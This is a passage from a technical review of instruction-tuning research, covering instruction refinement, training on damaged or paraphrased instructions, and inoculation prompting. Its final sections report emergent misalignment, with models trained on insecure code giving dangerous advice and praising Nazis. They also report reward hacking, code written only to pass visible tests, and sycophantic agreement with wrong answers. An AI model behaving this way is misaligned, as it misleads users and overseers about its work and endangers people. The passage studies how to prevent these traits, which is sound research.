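| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 11.90% | 18.78% | 12.95% | 14.60% |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary | 5.91% | 8.86% | 7.80% | 8.21% |
| MT-Bench, win rate | 39.7% | 47.8% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| MT-Bench, score | 4.91 | 5.38 | 5.03 | 4.96 |
| Evol-Instruct, win rate | 33.3% | 35.8% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
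| Evol-Instruct, score | 6.15 | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.24 |

Llama improved on every measure. Mistral's gains were smaller, but both of its single-answer scores fell slightly. With SimPO, a related method that doesn't use a fixed copy of the model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.90 to 20.30 per cent for Llama and from 16.83 to 17.40 per cent for Mistral.

Other ways of changing the data did not improve Llama's length-controlled win rate, which was 11.90 per cent with the original data. Training on paraphrased instructions gave 9.75 per cent, removing examples with low reward scores gave 9.00 per cent, and revising the responses while keeping the instructions gave 11.81 per cent.

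Rewriting can help without the detailed ratings, even though paraphrasing scored low. In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote every instruction once. The win rate was 19.54 per cent when GPT-4o received the ratings and comments, and 16.23 per cent when it received only the general guidance to make the instruction clear, specific and complete. More than half of the improvement over the original data therefore did not depend on the ratings. Unlike a paraphrase, which restates an ambiguous question, this kind of rewriting can add what the question lacks.

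The size of the main gain also depends on an unusually low baseline. Lee and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on unrefined data in several experiments, and this baseline varied widely between them.

| Rewriting model | Reward model | Original | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ArmoRM | 11.90% | 18.78% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | ArmoRM | 17.59% | 19.00% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAssistant | 16.56% | 17.20% |
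| GPT-4o | ArmoRM to select, OpenAssistant to label | 11.71% | 13.86% |

Refinement raised the win rate each time, but by only 0.6 to 2.2 points outside the main experiment. In the first three rows, results vary much less with refined data than with the original data, so a typical gain may be well below seven points.

### Refining instructions during training

Lee and colleagues also tested refinement in online preference learning, where the model repeatedly writes new responses and learns from comparisons between them. They refined all the instructions once before each of three rounds. The table shows the results for three ways of deciding which response was better. SPA and the second method use the model's own probabilities, and SPA also smooths out uncertain judgements.

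| Source of the preference labels | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Ordinary AlpacaEval | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 21.52 → 21.81% | 22.89 → 23.60% | 5.48 → 5.49 |
| The model's own probabilities | 24.62 → 25.03% | 18.40 → 25.53% | 5.68 → 5.49 |
| A separate reward model | 19.92 → 20.62% | 11.78 → 11.51% | 5.40 → 5.33 |

The length-controlled gains are all below one point. In the second row, the ordinary win rate rose by seven points but the length-controlled rate by only 0.4, which suggests that the refined model won more often largely because it wrote longer answers. On Evol-Instruct, the win rate with a separate reward model fell from 47.0 to 44.3 per cent.

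Lee and colleagues found that the larger losses tended to occur on tasks with strict formats or exact answers. One request was for a JSON dictionary of the people, organisations and places in an article. The model trained on original instructions produced only the dictionary, while the model trained on refined instructions first wrote a list that included "skilled workforce" and "job opportunities".

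### New instructions bring new responses

Whenever Lee and colleagues refined an instruction, they also replaced both responses. Any improvement in the trained model could therefore have come from the clearer instructions, the better responses or both. Lee and colleagues explain it mostly through the responses, arguing that a model writes better ones when the instruction is clear. If so, refinement would be a useful way to produce training data even if the wording had no further effect once the responses were written.

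The loop also gives weak instructions more chances to produce good responses. A low reward can be due to chance, and drawing two more responses to the same instruction would often raise it. A fair control would redraw responses equally often without changing the instruction. However, redrawing until the rewards are high cannot explain the whole result, because the win rate also rose when GPT-4o rewrote every instruction exactly once.

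Revising the responses alone gave no improvement, but this does not establish that the instruction was the important part. Testing that would require responses of equal quality, and a reviser who sees only "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" cannot supply the missing context.

A cleaner experiment would keep the new responses but restore the original instructions before training. If the model did equally well, the refined wording would have mattered only because it led to better responses. Pairing the new instructions with the old responses works only if those responses still answer the instructions. Liang and colleagues could do this because they changed the format rather than the request, and the average gain was half a point. CoachLM's data would also suit a swap, since most of its instructions never changed.

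Current practice often rewrites the instruction and the answer in a single step. For part of the training data of a Japanese and English model, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using eight prompts to have gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rewrite a question as a clear, self-contained instruction and write an accurate, complete answer. This may produce good data, but comparing the data before and after cannot isolate the effect of the instructions, because the answers change too. Similarly, the P3 comparison could not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the choice of tasks.

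### Changed intent and lost variety

A language model prompted to preserve an instruction's intent when rewriting it sometimes changes that intent. Lee and colleagues had three people compare each of 60 original instructions with its refined version. The majority judged the intent the same in 66.7 per cent of cases, slightly different in 21.7 per cent and substantially different in 8.3 per cent, with no majority in the rest. Lee and colleagues report that the core task stayed intact in 88.4 per cent of cases, but this figure combines the first two groups, so it includes rewrites that changed constraints or output formats.

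Rewriting an instruction sometimes requires a small change to the task. "Create a sentence using five synonyms" doesn't specify a word, so the revision specified synonyms of "happy". A larger change can remove something worth learning. One instruction was about how to chop vegetables with a corkscrew, and the revision was about how to chop them safely with a knife. The new request is easier to answer well, but it doesn't teach the model to tell a user that a corkscrew is the wrong tool.

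*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a prompt for rewriting English coding data that requires the model to keep background passages word for word and to add only a short, neutral description where essential context is missing. This protects the original background, but the model must still guess the missing context.

Rewriting can also make instructions too similar, in wording or in the kinds of problem they contain. Lee and colleagues found that SimPO's results worsened at the highest thresholds, where the loop rewrites the most instructions. They suspect that the responses became less varied, but did not test this separately. The string-replacement experiments showed that too little variety in instructions can prevent a model from learning to apply new ones. However, a rewritten collection of 32,000 requests is far more varied than the training sets in those experiments.

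Refined instructions may also be cleaner than the ones users write. Real users leave out context, make mistakes and ask questions with false premises, and a model trained on instructions with all of these problems repaired gets less practice handling them. This risk is plausible partly because some models have improved after training on deliberately damaged instructions. A direct test would compare models trained on refined and unrefined instructions using raw user requests, including some that the model should answer with a question or a correction.

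### Chat benchmarks and held-out tasks

The rewriting studies also measure success in different ways. Liang and colleagues tested models on tasks kept out of training and compared the answers with fixed references. In AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct, a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. These evaluations do not hold out whole types of request, and the judge may reward detail, organisation or tone as well as success at the task. A higher win rate means that the judge chose the model's answers more often, which is weaker evidence that the model can now do an unfamiliar task from its instruction.

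Lee and colleagues ran one experiment with fixed answers, training Llama on medical preference data and testing it on medical questions. Refinement raised accuracy from 53.4 to 53.7 per cent on MedQA and from 49.6 to 50.2 on MedMCQA. In six medical and biological subjects from MMLU, three scores rose, two stayed the same and one fell.

The largest relative gain was on PubMedQA, from 19.6 to 25.4 per cent. Its questions call for "yes", "no" or "maybe", so random guessing would score about 33 per cent. Before preference learning, the model scored only 2.2 per cent. Scores so far below chance suggest the model often failed to give a permitted answer. Much of the improvement may come from answering in the required form more often, as in Kung and Peng's tests of T0, rather than from better medical reasoning.

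## Training on damaged or varied wording

Repairing every flawed instruction before training may give a model too few examples of the flawed instructions that users write. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged the training instructions on purpose. Even damaging every instruction changed the scores by less than a point for most of their models.

### Six kinds of damage

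Alajrami and colleagues combined 122,806 examples from three collections: 52,002 from GPT4-Alpaca (Alpaca's requests with responses from GPT-4), 55,793 from Super-NaturalInstructions and 15,011 from Dolly, which people wrote by hand. They made five versions of this training set, damaging the instructions in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the examples. They left the inputs and responses unchanged. Each damaged instruction received one of six perturbations, which were used equally often.

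| Perturbation | Instruction |
|---|---|
| None | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form. |
| Delete common words such as "the" | Rewrite given paragraph shorter, easier understand form. |
| Shuffle a quarter of the words | Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier, the to understand form. |
| Delete a quarter of the words | Rewrite the paragraph in shorter, easier to form. |
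| Replace a quarter of the words | Rewrite the previous paragraph in a new, easier to understand it. |
| Insert extra words | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter form, easier than to understand form better. |
| Misspell a quarter of the words | Rewrite the givdn paragraphu in a shorter, easier to understand frm. |

The two versions with deletions are illustrations that follow the study's rules, and the others come from the study itself. The study used BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, to choose both the replacement words and the inserted words.

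A reader could still work out most of these requests, but the version with replaced words no longer asks for a shorter text. Only a sixth of the damaged instructions had words replaced, and many replacements would have been harmless, so relatively few of the training instructions can have become wrong.

Alajrami and colleagues trained pretrained Qwen-2.5 models (7 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion) on each version. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested the models on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), with both intact and damaged instructions.

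### Effects on clean and damaged tests

The table shows how many points a model gained or lost when all its training instructions were damaged, compared with when none were. The test instructions were intact. The BIG-Bench Hard prompts contained three demonstrations with worked reasoning, and the GSM8K prompts contained eight.

| Model | MMLU, no demonstrations | MMLU, five demonstrations | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
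|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama, 8B | −0.4 | +0.2 | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, 72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama, 70B | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Fifteen of the 16 changes are below one point. The exception is Llama-8B on BIG-Bench Hard, whose score did not change steadily with the amount of damage. It scored 63.0 after clean training, 66.0 with a quarter of the instructions damaged, 62.7 with half, 62.9 with three-quarters and 66.2 with all of them. Chance is a likely explanation. Alajrami and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but these are 0.0 for every model on intact MMLU, which suggests that they repeated the test and not the training. Scores from two training runs on the same data might differ by more than most of the changes in the table.

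The paper's appendix reports results without demonstrations. These are a better test of whether a model can read a damaged instruction, because models trained on clean definitions already tolerate a great deal of damage when the prompt contains solved examples. The next table gives MMLU accuracy without demonstrations when every test instruction was damaged. The last two columns show how far each model's accuracy fell from its level with intact instructions.

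| Model | Before tuning | After clean training | After fully damaged training | Fall, clean training | Fall, damaged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 66.3 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama, 8B | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.7 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen, 72B | 77.3 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Llama, 70B | 67.3 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

All four models did slightly better after training on damaged instructions, so the benefit is probably real. But this training removed less than a tenth of the harm that damaged instructions caused at test time.

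### Qwen-7B on BIG-Bench Hard

The largest gain on a damaged test was in a model that training on clean wording had made more fragile. The first two score columns below are for prompts with worked reasoning, and the last two are for direct-answer prompts.

| Training of Qwen-7B | Reasoning, intact test | Reasoning, damaged test | Direct, intact test | Direct, damaged test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 54.9 | 31.0 | 14.5 |
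| Clean instructions | 66.8 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 43.2 |
| Half damaged | 67.0 | 54.8 | 50.2 | 41.9 |
| All damaged | 66.6 | 53.8 | 50.0 | 42.1 |

With worked reasoning, training on intact instructions did not change the model's score on intact instructions but lowered its score on damaged ones by 4.3 points. Apparently the model had learned to rely more on well-formed wording. Damaging half the training instructions prevented nearly all of that loss but did not make the model better than it was before tuning. Comparing only the two tuned models would make this look like a 4.2-point gain in robustness.

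The pattern reverses with direct answers. Clean training raised the score on damaged instructions from 14.5 to 43.2, compared with 41.9 when half the training instructions were damaged. Much of the rise probably comes from learning to give an answer in the expected form. Clean training also raised the other three models' scores on damaged prompts with worked reasoning, so the fragility is limited to one model and one kind of prompt.

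### GSM8K scores that rise with damage

Some of the GSM8K results cannot be ordinary accuracy. These are the scores of the untuned Qwen-7B with worked reasoning:

| Test instructions damaged | Score | Score divided by the share damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.9 | – |
| 25% | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 22.9 | 45.8 |
| 75% | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| 100% | 42.7 | 42.7 |

With a quarter of the instructions damaged, the model should still score about 60 even if it failed every damaged problem, because the other three-quarters are intact. Instead it scored 12.5, and its score then rose as more of the instructions were damaged. The same thing happened with all four models, before and after tuning.

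Judging by the last column, the evaluator may have given credit only for damaged problems but divided by the total number of problems, which would produce scores like these. Whatever the cause, the columns for damaged GSM8K instructions cannot be used as measures of accuracy. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that smaller models prefer less damage in mathematical tasks because incomplete instructions hurt multi-step reasoning. On intact GSM8K instructions, though, Qwen-7B's scores after the five kinds of training ranged only from 80.0 to 81.1, and Llama-8B's from 57.4 to 58.5.

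### Noise as regularisation

Alajrami and colleagues suggest that damaged instructions act as regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. They cite a 1995 result by Bishop about adding random noise to a network's inputs. For small noise, and a network that already fits the data well, the expected squared error is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\right]\approx(f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$$

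Here f(x) is the network's output, y is the correct value, ε is the noise and σ² is its variance. The last term is larger when the output changes more sharply with the input, so noise has the same effect as a penalty on oversensitive networks. By analogy, a model trained to give the same response to "the given paragraph" and "the givdn paragraphu" should depend less on exact wording.

The analogy is loose, because deleting a word can be a large change and may alter the correct response. Regularisation is meant to prevent overfitting, so it should also improve results on intact instructions, but training on damaged instructions mostly did not. The best support for the analogy comes from Llama-70B, where this training raised MMLU scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points on intact instructions and by 1.2 to 1.4 on fully damaged ones.

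A simpler explanation for the lack of harm is that the model hardly needed the training instructions. If an example contains a long paragraph and a short, plain version of it, the task is fairly obvious however garbled the instruction is. Alajrami and colleagues also consider this explanation, and in a separate experiment they trained Llama-8B on GPT4-Alpaca with all the words in every instruction shuffled. It scored 62.3 on BIG-Bench Hard and 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 after training on the original instructions. Shuffling caused no apparent loss, and the differences are little more than one standard deviation.

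Many requests in Alpaca and Dolly have no separate input from which a model could infer the task. For these requests, what the model learned in pretraining must be part of the reason scrambled instructions did little damage. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* removed the instructions altogether in its response-tuning experiments, and the resulting models still followed instructions, so the small effect of scrambling is unsurprising.

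Damaging the instructions may also help by weakening the effect of harmful tuning. Training Llama-8B on intact Dolly instructions lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard from 65.8 to 62.5 and on GSM8K from 55.8 to 50.0. Training on the same instructions with common words removed gave very slightly higher scores, 63.1 and 50.5. This improvement over clean tuning is less impressive because the untuned model scored higher on both benchmarks.

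The damage did little harm because the instructions were redundant, and the small gains on damaged tests came from practice with damaged text. To separate regularisation from redundancy, researchers could pair each input with several different tasks, so that the input no longer reveals which one applies. Damaging the instructions should then still help if regularisation is the main effect, but lower scores if the inputs were compensating for the damage.

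### More templates per dataset

Varied wording gives a model practice with unfamiliar phrasing without making any instruction harder to understand. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* tested this by training T0 with different numbers of templates while keeping the datasets and training steps the same. Training on one randomly chosen template per dataset gave much better results on held-out tasks than no instruction tuning, but did not consistently make the model less sensitive to wording. The table shows the effects of adding templates or datasets. "Spread" is the interquartile range of accuracy across test templates, which covers the middle half of the scores.

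| Change in training | Higher median | Narrower spread |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5.7 templates per dataset | 8 of 11 datasets | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.03, adding templates that change the task | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| From 39 to 49 training datasets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| From 49 to 55 training datasets | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

More datasets raised performance but usually did not narrow the spread, so variety of tasks and variety of wording seem to have different effects. The evidence for templates is moderate. If each result were a coin toss, at least eight of the 11 datasets would improve about 11 per cent of the time. Three of the 11 are also rounds of the same entailment test, and the single-template model depended on one random draw of templates.

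In a similar test of FLAN, extra templates made almost no difference. Sanh and colleagues suspect that their results differed because their own templates varied more in length and style. In one of their templates, for example, an administrator of the website Quora asks whether to merge two questions. But the two projects also used different kinds of model, so this explanation remains a guess.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a newer comparison, supports the T0 result. Average and worst-case Rouge-L generally rose with the number of training templates per dataset, although a small Llama model did better with two than with three. Choosing one good template instead is difficult, because models agreed on the best one for only about 30 per cent of datasets.

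### Training on paraphrases

Paraphrases may help more when training explicitly links them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, continued training Alpaca on 25 FLAN datasets, giving each example a second instruction with the same meaning. Besides the ordinary loss, they used

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}}$$

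s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the model's representations of an example under its two instructions. Each s⁻ is the similarity to an example with the same instruction but a different input and answer. The constant τ sets how heavily the loss weights the most similar examples. Training therefore makes the model's representations of an example more similar across paraphrased instructions, and less similar to those of examples with different answers.

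The table gives average accuracy on ten language-understanding datasets. The tasks had appeared in training, and only the instructions were new. The "Ordinary loss" column is for a model trained on the same data without the contrastive loss.

| Test instructions | Ordinary loss | With contrastive loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 69.2 | 71.1 | +1.9 |
| Misspelled words | 65.6 | 69.4 | +3.8 |
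| Replaced words | 63.1 | 67.5 | +4.4 |
| Random characters added | 65.8 | 68.8 | +3.0 |
| Paraphrased | 67.9 | 69.4 | +1.5 |

Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points, while these five rows average 2.9. The model was trained only on paraphrases but improved most on instructions with replaced or misspelled words, so a model can become more robust to damaged instructions without training on them. Some of the gain could come from the model getting better at the tasks themselves, because it also learned to separate examples with different answers. By task, the largest gains were in judging grammar (6.3 points) and recognising paraphrases (5.4).

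Varying the instruction during training also helps when a developer wants a model for only one task. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on one task at a time, switching among 400 instructions written by language models. (Chenxing Wei, the lead author, is not the Wei of FLAN.) On 50 new instructions, accuracy averaged 87.6 per cent over five datasets, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across instructions. Training with one human-written instruction gave 81.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The 87.6 per cent figure uses the best settings for each dataset, but a single default setting gave 87.5 per cent. In most cases, about ten instructions were enough to get most of the benefit.

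*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) found that training a model to give consistent answers across more prompt formats generally improved its results on formats not used in training. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning programming models on perturbed data instead of clean data made them more robust but slightly worse on clean tasks.

Learning a task makes a model somewhat robust to rewording, even when the training instruction never varies. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction per model. The table shows the standard deviation of a ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, across ten new paraphrases of the instruction.

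| Model | Before tuning | Short training instruction | Detailed training instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Tuning reduced sensitivity by 54 to 71 per cent in the two smaller models. In the largest model, sensitivity did not change by a statistically reliable amount under either instruction, though the difference between the two instructions was statistically reliable. The detailed instruction defined relevance more strictly and explicitly, yet tuning with it produced a more sensitive model with a slightly lower average score. Choi cautions that the cause is unclear because the instructions differ in both length and content.

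The scoring method can also change the conclusion. On a shopping-search task, Qwen3-8B became more sensitive after tuning when scored on the answers it generated. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity fell after tuning with one instruction and barely changed after tuning with the other. The model generated a permitted label more than 99 per cent of the time, so formatting errors do not explain the difference between the two methods.

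Training on varied or damaged wording could teach a model to ignore the instruction. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found no sign of this in robot-control models. It compared models trained on paraphrases with a control trained for the same number of steps on the original wording. The paraphrase-trained models did better on unfamiliar phrasings. When given the wrong instruction, they succeeded at the original task only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of the time, so they still depended on what the instruction meant.

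### Surface errors and wrong content

These results can be consistent with the gains from instruction refinement because many kinds of damage leave the task recoverable. In the earlier film-review example, an intact instruction such as "Is this review positive?" provides 0.69 nats of information about the answer. The table shows how much of that information remains after three kinds of damage.

| Damage | Information left (nats) |
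|---|---|
| Every instruction contains a readable misspelling | 0.69 |
| Every instruction loses one of its four words at random | 0.52 |
| A quarter of the instructions have "positive" and "negative" swapped | 0.13 |

A misspelling loses no information if the model can still identify the intended word. Random deletion removes the decisive word a quarter of the time, but it leaves a visible gap. The model can guess when the word is missing and rely on the instruction otherwise, which preserves three-quarters of the information. A swapped instruction has no visible sign of error, so swapping makes every instruction less reliable, including the accurate ones.

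*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of damaging the inputs and answers in training data, but does not test damaged instructions. The researchers put typing or grammatical errors into the inputs of 20 to 40 per cent of the training examples, or gave that share wrong answers. The results below are for models trained with 40 per cent of examples damaged, using a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters and Llama-2-7B. The scores are accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering and BLEU for translation.

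| Task and model | Clean | Typing errors | Grammatical errors | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 85.1 |
| Question answering, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 49.7 |
| Question answering, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 44.5 | 44.2 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 50.4 |

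Surface errors made almost no difference, while wrong answers seriously harmed performance in two of the three tasks. A wrong answer is close to a wrong instruction, because if a favourable review appears with "Is this review positive?" and "no", the mismatch is the same whether someone changed the answer or the question. With 40 per cent of the pairs wrong, an ideal learner would still choose the right label, but Qwen2's accuracy fell by 37 points, so real models can lose accuracy well before half the data are wrong. More wrong answers did not always do more harm, however. Llama-2 scored much lower on question answering with 30 per cent wrong answers (52.2) than with 40 per cent.

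Wrong instructions do less harm if they are wrong in the same way every time. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned models on small sets of entailment examples, using the same template in training and testing. Models learned as fast with an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes as with a proper instruction. Results with misleading templates were mixed, but every model did significantly worse with at least one of the two kinds, moderate or extreme. The 3-billion-parameter T0, for instance, learned more slowly when the template asked about something unrelated, such as whether the text was sports news. A model can treat a fixed template as an arbitrary label for the task, which it cannot do when accurate and wrong instructions are mixed.

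Refinement mostly addresses missing or confused content. The question about the needle in the monkey's ear was spelled correctly but did not identify the needle. Adding spelling mistakes to such a question would change little, and correcting them would not supply the missing information. A developer could therefore leave typing errors in the training instructions and still have good reason to repair instructions that omit or misstate the task.

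## Same responses, different instructions: effects on the traits a model acquires

The instructions in training data can also influence which features of a response a model carries over to other situations. Researchers can isolate this effect by training two models on identical responses with different instructions, then testing both without those instructions. Any difference between the models must come from the wording of the training instructions. The rewriting studies could not isolate this effect because their new instructions usually came with new responses.

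### Insecure code for a stated purpose

Betley and colleagues used this design as a control in their 2025 study of emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned models on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for it, and the responses did not mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o trained this way gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when the questions resembled coding prompts. The answers included dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis.

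The control kept the insecure responses and changed only the users' messages, which now asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that unrequested insecure code implies a malicious assistant, while a helpful assistant might well write the same code for a teacher.

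Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the control data seven times. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either prompt. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time when the prompt used the educational wording. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose had therefore confined some of the misalignment to prompts like those in training.

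### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two groups published a general method based on this idea, called inoculation prompting. The training prompts include an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait of the responses, and the developer removes this instruction at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before the user's first message. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, put it in the user's message, which had harmed the wanted skills less in early tests.

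In one experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems with answers in capitalised Spanish. The training data contained no capitalised English and no Spanish in ordinary letters. The table shows how often the models produced each of these when the only instruction in the test prompt was to be a concise, helpful assistant.

| Instruction in training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
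|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

Each instruction largely stopped the trait it named from carrying over, while the other trait still carried over. When the test prompt did not include the request to be concise, the 75 per cent figure fell to 35 per cent, so the result also depends on the test prompt. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

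They then tested three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 in all three cases, and the finding held for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it when tested without the instruction, and they did about as well on two knowledge benchmarks as models trained without inoculation.

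Wichers and colleagues used training data that taught a useful skill together with a fault.

| Data and model | Unwanted trait | An instruction that worked | Effect on the wanted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems, Qwen2-7B | Code written to pass only the visible test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | More correct solutions than after ordinary training |
| Restaurant reviews, Llama-3-8B | Higher scores for any review that mentions ambiance | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" | Recovered much of the lost accuracy |
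| Greatest common divisors, Gemma-2B | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | Slightly lower accuracy |
| Replies to Reddit posts, Qwen2-7B | Harassment | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" | Slightly more persuasive replies |

With two of the four instructions, the model solved more of the Python problems correctly after training than before, even though every training solution was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks.

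Small changes in wording could have a large effect. On the divisor problems, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but usually left the model just as likely to agree with wrong answers.

### Why an unrelated instruction fails

An instruction reduces what a model has to learn from a response if it already makes that response likely. Suppose an untrained model would write a certain hacked solution with a probability of 0.01 after a neutral prompt and 0.5 after a request for a hack. The loss is 4.6 with the neutral prompt and 0.69 with the request, before any training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the difference as

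$$A=\log\pi_0(y\mid x,\text{instruction})-\log\pi_0(y\mid x,\text{neutral prompt})$$

where π₀ is the model before training, x is the input and y is the response. Here A is ln 50, or about 3.9. An instruction such as "Do not write any code in C#" leaves the probability of a Python hack near 0.01, so A is about zero and training still has to teach the model to hack.

Both groups tested this explanation with control instructions. Wichers and colleagues found that the C# instruction and others unrelated to hacking worked much worse than requests for hacks. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely matched one of their effective instructions but left out the statement that the code often contains subtle errors. The placebo did not prevent emergent misalignment. The benefit therefore cannot come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

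Another experiment by Tan and colleagues tested whether the effect of an instruction depends on the model's earlier training. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" in every prompt. The model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training on German answers made the model speak German as Bob too. "You are Alice" kept German from spreading to Bob only if the model already associated Alice with German.

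Adding the same sentence to every example can change what the model learns because of associations the model already has, even though the sentence carries no information, in the sense used in the theory section, about which response is correct.

### A mathematical model

Wichers and colleagues describe the process with a simple equation. Let T be the strength of a trait, such as the percentage of answers that show it. The predicted change in the trait, tested without the instruction, is

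$$T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}}=k\,(T^*-T_{\text{elicited}})$$

T* is the trait level that training rewards, and T_elicited is the level the instruction produces before training. The difference between them is how much training still has to change the trait when the instruction is present. The factor k is the share of that change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. The equation assumes that training brings the trait to T*.

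Suppose a model shows an unwanted trait in 5 per cent of its answers and a wanted skill in 20 per cent, and the training data would raise these rates to 90 and 80 per cent. The figures below are invented and use k = 0.8 whenever the training prompt contains an extra instruction.

| Instruction in training | Unwanted trait elicited before training | Unwanted trait after training | Wanted skill elicited before training | Wanted skill after training |
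|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 90 | 20 | 80 |
| Unrelated | 5 | 73 | 20 | 68 |
| Weak request for the trait | 30 | 53 | 20 | 68 |
| Strong request for the trait | 85 | 9 | 20 | 68 |
| Strong request that also elicits the skill | 85 | 9 | 70 | 28 |

For the strong request, the unwanted trait rises by 0.8 × (90 − 85) = 4 points, to 9, and the wanted skill rises by 0.8 × (80 − 20) = 48 points, to 68. In the last row, the instruction already brings out the skill, so training raises it by only 8 points. A good instruction therefore elicits the unwanted trait strongly without eliciting the wanted skill. A developer can check both before training.

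Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in a small test with GPT-4.1 mini. When the training responses were playful and brief, an instruction to be brief removed nearly all the learned brevity but kept most of the playfulness. When the responses were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also prevented the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be warm. Across 32 combinations of traits and instructions, k was usually close to 1.

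In the main experiments, instructions that elicited a trait more strongly before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But several instructions protected Qwen2-7B even though none made it hack before training, which the equation does not predict. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to elicit harmful traits before training, perhaps because the untuned models refused. The equation is more useful for explaining why some instructions work better than others than for predicting exact results.

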